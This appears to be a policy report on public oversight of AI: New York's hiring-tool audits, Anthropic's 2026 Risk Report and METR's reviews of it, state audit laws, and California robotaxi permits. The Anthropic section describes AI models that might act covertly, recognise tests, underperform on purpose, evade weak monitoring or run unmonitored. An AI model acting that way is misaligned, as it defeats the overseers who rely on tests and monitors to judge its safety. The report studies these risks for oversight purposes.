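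The department had taken its list of companies from the work of Cornell and the ACLU, so the published audits did reach readers who could use them to help the city begin its checks. But every company on the list had already published something, so the department could not find employers that used a covered tool and had posted nothing by checking only those companies.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and few arrived. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling will solve only part of the problem, because the department asks for the name and type of the tool in each complaint, and an applicant can't supply these if nobody told her a tool was involved.

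In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train its staff, track complaints, monitor the yearly audits and consult experts in the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had listed. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Their firm gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, though their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

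Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff in 2026, and Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of the year. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and public report on how such tools affect employees. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the city as moving from warnings to a more concrete strategy.

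The rules for employers have stayed the same under the new leadership. In late July 2026 the department's page for the rule still showed only the version that took effect in July 2023. A month later its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, said people could report a missing audit, summary or notice, and linked to a complaint form. It also still said that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023. More staff may catch more employers that break the law, but the current rule still uses the narrow definition, allows notice on a careers page and does not guarantee an alternative.

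### Giving applicants a part in the audit

Nobody in a New York audit represents the applicants. The employer or vendor hires the auditor, and the city specifies the calculations that an audit must include at a minimum. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, recommends that auditors directly involve the people a system is most likely to harm and take account of reports of actual harm. It also recommends that organisations notify people who are subject to algorithmic decisions.

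Applicants could change what auditors test. Local Law 144 requires figures for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues note that Groves's team traced this narrow focus partly to industry lobbying. The thousands of people who have joined the case against Workday allege age discrimination, which New York auditors don't have to test for. A group that included older and disabled applicants would presumably have asked first about age, timed tests and video interviews.

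Applicants could also help with the missing data. They may leave the race question blank because they don't trust the employer with the answer, and an auditor could ask them what would change their minds. Applicants could also read the audit summary before the employer posts it. A test of hiring audits modeled on the supermarket card experiment seems worthwhile.

The city consulted the public about the rule, but not about any particular tool. Its page shows 19 online comments on the revised draft. The commenters included Workday, the New York Civil Liberties Union and a trade body for personnel managers. Two audit firms, Holistic AI and BABL AI, also commented, and together they later produced over a third of the reports in the ACLU team's collection. The department held a separate session for worker and civil rights advocates in May 2023, but it had published the final rule the month before,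 so they could no longer influence it.

Involving applicants is difficult. They have no union or membership list, and a dozen of them can't represent the hundreds of thousands who apply to one hospital group in a year. Most have no training in statistics, and employers would worry about confidential data and lawsuits. An auditor could address much of this by asking applicants what to test and whether the summary makes sense, while doing the calculations alone. Civil rights and disability organisations could supply experienced participants.

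The panels need not be expensive either, because vendors sell the same tool to many employers. Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors behind all 116 audits, so one panel for each vendor's tools would cover a large part of the market. The auditor would have to publish the panel's requests and explain any refusal. Otherwise, the employer could advertise the panel and ignore it.

### Notice in newer state laws

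Newer state laws emphasize telling people about AI more than auditing it. Illinois has required notice of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and prohibits its discriminatory use, according to the National Law Review (2026). Connecticut has passed a broad AI law, SB5, whose rule on mass layoffs also requires disclosure. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for employers in California. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for hiring decisions. Putting notice first is better for applicants, because they must know about the software before they can look for its audit. But a notice alone won't show them whether the software works equally well for people like them, and if most employers use AI,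 a sentence saying so in every job advertisement will soon give them very little information.

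## A frontier company's risk report and its outside review

The writer of a safety case chooses both the argument and the evidence, and has to persuade a sceptical reader that a system is safe enough, whereas a New York auditor calculates the figures that the city asks for. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long asked its suppliers for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", and companies developing driverless cars now write safety cases too. Among frontier AI companies, Anthropic has probably come closest to publishing one. Its August 2026 Risk Report argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of the argument.

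### Building a safety case

The writer splits a top claim into sub-claims, each supported by evidence, and argues that if all the sub-claims are true, the top claim must be true. A careful writer also lists what engineers call "defeaters", possible facts that would invalidate a step in the argument.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, have adapted this method to AI. Geoffrey Irving said in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that the institute planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and connects the results to the main claim.

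In a much simplified version, a company that wants to release a small model might make the top claim that the model won't noticeably help an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computers.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company has listed the main ways the model could help | Interviews with security experts, records of past attacks | Criminals may think of another way |
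| The test tasks are easier than a real break-in | Professionals' ratings of both | Some hospitals have very weak defences |
| The model fails the tasks | Results of repeated attempts | The model may do badly on purpose |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Logs, and a second team's results | Users may build better tools after release |

The argument holds only if all four sub-claims are true. If the company is 90 percent sure of each, and errors in them are independent, it can be only about 66 percent sure of all four together. A reviewer therefore learns more from challenging the weakest sub-claim than from rechecking the strongest.

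An argument of this kind also stops working as models improve. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, so it can't argue that Astra lacks the ability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out three other arguments for such a model. The developer can argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe, that the model can cause one but won't, or that credible AI advisers judge the model safe. Evidence for any of these is harder to get than evidence that a model fails a test.

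Someone who already believes a system is safe can write a bad safety case without noticing. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had generally assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the key dangers. The obvious protection is an outside reviewer who wants to find mistakes.

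### Anthropic's report of August 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and a review by METR. The report argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) made such reports a regular part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It now publishes one every three to six months, and the policy requires outside review in certain circumstances.

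The second regular report came out on August 14, 2026, and runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It deals with three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most formal and rests on eight claims, which are roughly these:

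1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't found and that affects their behaviour generally.
4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
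6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered, general misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four sub-claims, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately training models to be misaligned, the training it used for the current models, and its tests of those models. It also lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

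This part meets the definition of a safety case, except perhaps in its top claim. Anthropic rates the risk as "low", whereas the top claim of a safety case would be that the risk is small enough for a stated use. Readers still have to decide whether a low risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The report also covers models already in use, while a reactor's operator must make its safety case before starting the reactor. The arguments about automated research and weapons are less formal.

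Outsiders learned things from the report that had not appeared in any system card. Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", which its staff already used heavily to write software and generate training data. It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

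Anthropic's report also discusses an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted, according to the list of topics in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out such disclosures.

Anthropic withheld some text from an earlier risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, saying that publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. An internal team that looks for weaknesses in the company's reasoning received the full text. In the contents list of the first regular report, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with a note that it had redacted the appendix, so readers can't tell what it was about.

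### METR's reasons for agreeing

On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

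METR's reviewers were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports in a heading that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

The reviewers' reasons matter as much as their conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model is secretly misaligned (5 percent likely), the safeguards then fail (40 percent), and the model is capable enough to cause the catastrophe (5 percent). The chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who thinks the evidence can't support the first figure might raise it to 50 percent, which brings the overall chance to only 1 in 100. But if the next model is ten times as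 likely to be capable enough, the chance becomes 1 in 10. A rating that depends on limited capability can therefore go out of date quickly. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released Fable 5.2 three weeks later.

Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for removing the examples, since an account of what monitoring misses could help someone defeat it. But someone who read all 186 public pages carefully would probably have overestimated the monitoring, and could not have discovered the mistake without METR.

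METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review may have improved it for later readers.

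The disagreement went further in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said, with less confidence than before, that they had not. The threshold appears to be the one SiliconANGLE describes, AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began speeding it up.

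### Readers who could use the report

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2025) describes safety cases as a way to show a decision-maker that a system is safe, and gives boards, customers and third parties as examples. Anthropic's report suits those readers reasonably well. A director could ask why the sixth claim is only "somewhat likely", and a researcher could look for a mistake in the third. A lay reader would struggle with the report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's guide to the document, recommends reading it in full only to people with "186 pages of free time and a high tolerance for formal risk-decomposition prose".

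The blog summarizes the main changes in two paragraphs, including increases in two of Anthropic's four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". A citizen who learns of the increases can write to a legislator or support a campaign. She doesn't need to understand all eight claims, but she does need to know whether someone without a stake in the company has checked them.

Specialists outside the companies have trouble using such reports too. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks reviewers should spend less effort confirming a company's argument and more producing new evidence, and should publish as much of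 that evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

She expects this to help in three ways. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which today's reports don't describe in enough practical detail. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from fast progress than company employees do, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the reviewers. If reviewers publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly reviewer and few people will notice.

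Cotra's third point also applies to METR. METR's October verdict on Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on examples that only the company and its reviewers have seen, so readers have to trust how METR interprets them.

### What to do about withheld material

Companies have two good reasons to withhold evidence about risk. Describing a weak safeguard can help an attacker, and describing a training method can help a competitor. Some people at frontier companies would say the second reason also concerns safety, because disclosing a secret that helps a rival move faster may bring dangerous models sooner.

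The second reason can cover a great deal. In November, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would say the same, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

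A short public summary is the easiest remedy. Anthropic's report includes a summary of about four pages, and METR opens its November review with a single sentence stating its agreement and its main doubt. Most readers need little more than this. But a company's own summary can't correct a misleading impression caused by missing evidence, so someone outside the company who has seen the evidence should write or check the summary.

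Giving reviewers full access addresses that problem. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and they have company hardware and a place to work. Akinai (2026) adds in a Japanese news report that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review was done under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no cuts and that their conclusions did not change, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published without cuts.

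Closer access can make reviewers less independent. Those who work inside a company every day may come to share its assumptions, and they may hesitate to write something that would end their access. A government could reduce that hesitation by giving reviewers a legal right of access. The EU has a partial version of this, since developers of the riskiest general-purpose models send regulators confidential reports.

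The last remedy is for reviewers to say what they could not publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In the November study, METR went further and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

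California's SB 53 puts a similar duty on the companies themselves. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents the law requires it to publish, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe the kind of material it removed and why. Writing this description takes little work, and readers can learn a lot from it. Someone who learns that a company has removed examples of monitoring failures will read its praise of the monitoring more cautiously, even without seeing the examples.

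### Public comments on nuclear reactors

Britain's assessment of new nuclear reactors offers a way to involve the public in a highly technical safety case. In a Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before a company builds it at any particular site. The process takes years, about five in the case of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design that the regulators accepted in February 2022.

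The company publishes its safety and environmental documents online, leaving out sensitive security and commercial details. Anyone can send a question or comment during the assessment. The company has to reply, and the regulators, who have the full documents, see both the comment and the reply. The Environment Agency also consults the public on its provisional findings and publishes its response before it makes a decision.

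The comments seem to have changed the explanations more than the reactor designs. People often ask about radioactive waste, cost or whether Britain should have nuclear power at all. The regulators answer the questions within their remit and explain which ones fall outside it. The best-known design change came from specialists. In 2009, British, French and Finnish regulators questioned whether the French EPR reactor's everyday control systems were separate enough from its emergency ones. The designers then added a backup safety system that doesn't rely on computers to the British version.

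This result is modest, and a critic could fairly call the comment process a courtesy. But it lets people speak before the decision and get a written answer, and readers of Anthropic's report can do neither. The regulators can also refuse the design, whereas METR can only publish its disagreement, and Anthropic may use or release a model anyway.

AI companies could copy the exchange of questions but not the timetable, because a five-year assessment would outlast dozens of models. Risk reports appear two to four times a year, and Anthropic could collect questions between them, answer the common ones and pass the full list to its outside reviewers. Most questions would probably be basic or hostile, but some would come from hospital security staff or biologists who know of a danger the company has missed. Those questions would bear directly on the company's seventh claim.

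### State laws on outside audits

Anthropic invited METR's review, but Illinois will require frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law sets rules on giving auditors access, keeping the results and publishing them. The public should therefore see at least part of what the auditors find.

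California's SB 53 makes large developers describe the role of outside evaluators but doesn't make them hire any. The state has since passed two laws to prepare for audits. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is studying its own licensing system.

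New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Companies must send these reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. The act doesn't require an outside audit, so the state will have to rely on what companies report and what its own officials can find out.

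The Transparency Coalition, which commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, compares the new auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books. The comparison is useful, but accountants have had more than a century to agree on what correct books look like. AI auditors will mostly check whether a company obeys the law and follows its own safety procedures. A company that carried out every step it promised could pass that audit with an argument as weak as the one METR found in February's report. Illinois would do more for the public if it also required auditors to say whether they believed the company's conclusion, and why.

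## Driverless car permits in California

California can keep a driverless car off the road, whereas METR could only publish its doubts about Anthropic's models. The people exposed to these cars include pedestrians, other drivers and emergency crews, none of whom chose the product. They can tell more easily than a job applicant that AI is involved, because they can see that a passing taxi has no driver. But they can't tell by looking how safely it drives or what its maker has told the regulators.

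### Two permits

A company needs two permits to carry paying passengers in driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle can drive safely and approves the roads, hours and weather in which it may operate. The company must get the other permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services.

| | DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|
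| Subject | The vehicle's technical ability to drive safely | The passenger service |
| Main evidence | Test mileage, a description of a safety case, a plan for dealing with emergency crews | The DMV permit, 30 days of operation on California roads, a plan for getting passengers' consent, a passenger safety plan |
| Public input | Comments on proposed rules | Objections to each application, comments on the draft decision |

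The DMV requirements come from rules it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The CPUC requirements are those it applied to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the new DMV rules do not change the CPUC requirements.

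Passengers get the most from this process. The company must tell them that the car has no driver, let them accept or decline the ride, respond to them during the trip and deal with their complaints. Pedestrians get nothing comparable. The CPUC reasons that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa", which is true of a crash between two cars. But a taxi that runs over a fire hose can endanger the public without its passengers noticing.

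The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) invited anyone to object to Waymo's application, though few pedestrians would have heard about the invitation. Waymo sent the application to the mailing lists of three CPUC proceedings, and the commission listed it in its Daily Calendar. The 20-day objection period included Christmas 2022, but the CPUC extended the deadline to the end of January 2023 after San Francisco's transport agencies asked for more time.

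### The vote of August 2023

Driverless cars were already on San Francisco's streets when the CPUC voted on permits for Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Both companies could give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour (CPUC, 2023). Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in some areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The companies wanted to charge throughout the city at all hours, which would make much larger fleets worthwhile. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Cruise had permission for 303 cars in the city and that its chief executive thought the streets could handle several thousand.

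San Francisco's transport agencies and the Mayor's Office of Disability objected to Waymo's application. They wanted the company to expand in steps, with limits on fleet size and no service downtown or at peak hours. They also asked for new performance measures and at least 30 days for the public to review the data before any expansion. Los Angeles's transport department and the California Transit Association had similar concerns, and the association cited driverless cars that had blocked buses and light rail.

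Another 38 organisations and politicians wrote in support, including the American Council of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. People affected by the cars were therefore on both sides. A blind San Franciscan is also exposed to the cars as a pedestrian, but may accept some risk for a taxi service she can use alone.

Three days before the vote, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, and colleagues presented the emergency services' case to the commission in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023). Over a year and a half, her department had logged 55 incidents in which driverless cars moved abruptly near crews, almost hit hoses and firefighters, or blocked fire engines inside their stations. The city's transport agency had logged about 600 unexpected stops and other traffic disruptions since June 2022.

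The CPUC called such incidents concerning but imposed no conditions to prevent them. Its staff ruled San Francisco's protest improper and treated it as a comment, because it reopened questions that the commission had settled in 2020 and relied on policy arguments. The commission would not restrict hours or areas because the DMV had already approved them, and it considered the city's concerns about vehicle safety to be the DMV's responsibility.

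The commission also found the city's evidence too weak. It said that "anecdotes" about emergency scenes were not a robust enough set of facts. It also criticised San Francisco's estimate that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of injury collisions than human drivers, which the city had apparently based on two collisions in about 1.9 million miles. That is about 105 per 100 million miles, but with so few collisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 380. In one of the two collisions, another car had hit the Waymo from behind and driven away.

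These criticisms are fair, but they apply to both sides. The commission cited Waymo's good safety record, but if 1.9 million miles were too few to show that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, they were also too few to show that the cars were safer. Better data might have settled the question, but the companies had claimed confidentiality for their quarterly reports to the CPUC, and the city could see only redacted versions. Most of the traffic blockages the city had documented didn't involve Waymo, but it couldn't tell whether that was because Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less.

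In the other collision, a driver and passenger said they were hurt when their car touched a pickup truck, and they blamed a nearby Waymo. Waymo reported that it had no evidence that any of the vehicles had touched. The CPUC used Waymo's description when it criticised the city's analysis, so the commission received the driver and passenger's account only through Waymo's summary.

On August 10, after six and a half hours of public comment, the commission approved both applications by three votes to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted to wait until November 1 so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021. The law barred him from voting on such matters only for his first year back. He acknowledged that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers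 did not yet exist, but believed the cars could make roads safer. Six days later, San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to put Waymo's approval on hold.

### What Cruise told regulators about a collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi's software had tracked her correctly until then, but it misclassified this second collision as a side impact. The taxi pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet instead of making an emergency stop. She suffered serious injuries.

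By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of the staff who met the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published in January 2024. In each meeting, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Internet problems in three meetings probably stopped officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The staff had assumed that officials would watch the video and ask questions.

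The public learned even less. Cruise issued its first press statement before its staff knew about the dragging. When they found out, Cruise didn't correct the statement and continued to show journalists incomplete video. According to the law firm, Cruise's leaders were fixated on making clear, correctly, that another driver had caused the accident.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Under the CPUC's rules, this automatically suspended its passenger service permit too. By then, Cruise's cars had stayed on the road for three weeks after the collision, running software that could make the same mistake again. Shiroma's delay might not have prevented the collision, since Cruise could already run free driverless rides across the city.

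Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The report was harsh on Cruise's managers, several of whom had already left. But the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, GM. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not describe GM's.

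Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Cruise settled with the CPUC in 2024 for $112,500 and with NHTSA for $1.5 million. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. This admission makes the law firm's conclusion about intent seem too favorable to Cruise. The fines were small for a subsidiary of GM, and losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

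Regulators who rely on a company's own account most need it to be open when openness would harm it most. The CPUC could examine Waymo's application for eight months and ask for anything missing. But after a collision, a regulator has to decide quickly whether the cars are safe to keep running, and the company holds the video and the vehicle's records. The company can also leave out the most important fact without lying. A rule could require it to hand over the full recording and a written description of everything the car did until its final stop, so that disclosure would at least not depend on the quality of a video call.

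### Safety cases and public data

The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comments and adopted them on April 28, 2026. Some took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in the others. Companies must test their vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

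Companies must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company must submit a comprehensive description of the case that explains how the evidence supports it. The company doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which the department says may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department chose not to require a single safety standard because none covers all of automated driving.

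This is practical, but the DMV may approve a vehicle without seeing an important test result, just as Anthropic's readers never saw the examples that worried METR. The DMV can now also demand specific information about incidents on public roads, which should make it harder for a company to repeat what Cruise did.

The department's announcement describes what companies must prepare and report to regulators, but does not mention publishing the safety cases. A pedestrian who wants to read one therefore has to rely on what companies choose to publish. In 2023 Waymo went beyond what the rules seem to require and published a paper explaining how it builds its safety case, including how it looks for dangers in the vehicle's design, driving and daily operation. The paper helps other engineers and regulators judge the method, but it doesn't contain the evidence behind any particular release, so readers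 can't use it to check whether Waymo was right to put its cars on a particular road.

Waymo also publishes comparisons with human drivers. It says its driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If these figures are roughly right, the commissioners who approved Waymo made a good decision with little evidence, and the limits San Francisco wanted might have delayed an improvement in safety.

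Crash figures can still miss a danger to a particular group. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing collided on Route 101, so a crash count would not include that incident, though it would matter a great deal to road workers. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen similar incidents, and resumed the rides in July after updating its software.

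On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo must show that it has fixed the problem before its cars can return, and it has also stopped freeway rides in other states. The order became public on November 17, when a newspaper reported it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). For six days, road workers and Waymo's passengers didn't know that the state had found the service dangerous, though the delay did not leave the workers in danger because the restriction was already in force.

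The public can also read the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA, though the companies write the descriptions and some details are redacted. Under the new rules, companies must give the DMV data on system failures, hard braking, miles driven and cars that get stuck, but this data will help pedestrians only if someone outside the department can see it. Companies no longer have to report every "disengagement", when the software switches off or a test driver takes over. The DMV dropped these reports because they counted cautious decisions by test drivers along with serious failures. Dropping them seems sensible, since a company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to intervene less.

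### What companies owe emergency crews

Emergency crews now have much clearer rights than in 2023. Companies must answer crews' calls within 30 seconds, give crews a way to take manual control of a car, and update their plans for working with crews every year. Local emergency officials can draw an electronic boundary around a fire or crash. The company must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes, and no more may enter until the emergency is over.

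Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Fox 11 Los Angeles) reports that the law on these notices sets no specific punishment for companies that receive many of them. The DMV can respond by restricting a company's fleet size, locations or speed.

These rights address failures that have already happened. According to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from the senator's office, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and emergency crews waited up to 53 minutes to reach the companies. But reaching a company by phone doesn't ensure that a stalled car gets moved. As late as August 2026, companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene, Conklin (2026) wrote on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

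The legislature passed SB 1246, which would guarantee emergency crews an on-site contact and require companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. A company would also pay a penalty to the local authority if its car blocked an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The governor appears to have signed the bill, because *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a new state rule with the same time limit. Thirty minutes is a long time for a fire engine to wait, so the penalty will punish the worst failures but do little about shorter ones.

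### Consultation without a veto

San Francisco's objections did not change the CPUC's 2023 decision. The CPUC met a basic requirement of consultation by answering them in writing, but it treated most of them as outside the scope of the application. It told the city to raise them in a separate process for changing the rules, while the companies expanded under the existing rules. It also refused Los Angeles's request to give cities their own power over permits.

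The objectors later got much of what they wanted, but cities and fire crews waited almost three years for the new rules. San Francisco had asked for public reports on unplanned stops. Companies must now report stuck cars to the DMV, though not to the public. The city had also asked for limits on fleet size and location, which the DMV can now impose when safety requires it. The hearings probably helped by putting the fire department's complaints on record, but the Cruise collision and a 2024 state law also contributed.

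Companies also benefited from consultation. The DMV had planned to require permits for the remote assistants who advise a car without driving it, but Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the final rules require them only for remote drivers. The department also changed several definitions at the industry's request. Unlike pedestrians, companies employ people to read hundreds of pages of draft rules and suggest different wording.

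There are good reasons not to give cities or fire departments a veto over the whole service. A fire chief sees the cars that block her engines, but not the crashes that a careful robotaxi avoids or the trips it makes possible for disabled people. One city could also block a service that people in neighbouring cities want. But the commission could have approved the permits on condition that the companies log every encounter with an emergency crew and share the records with the fire department. This would have cost the companies little and given the commission the systematic evidence it said was missing.

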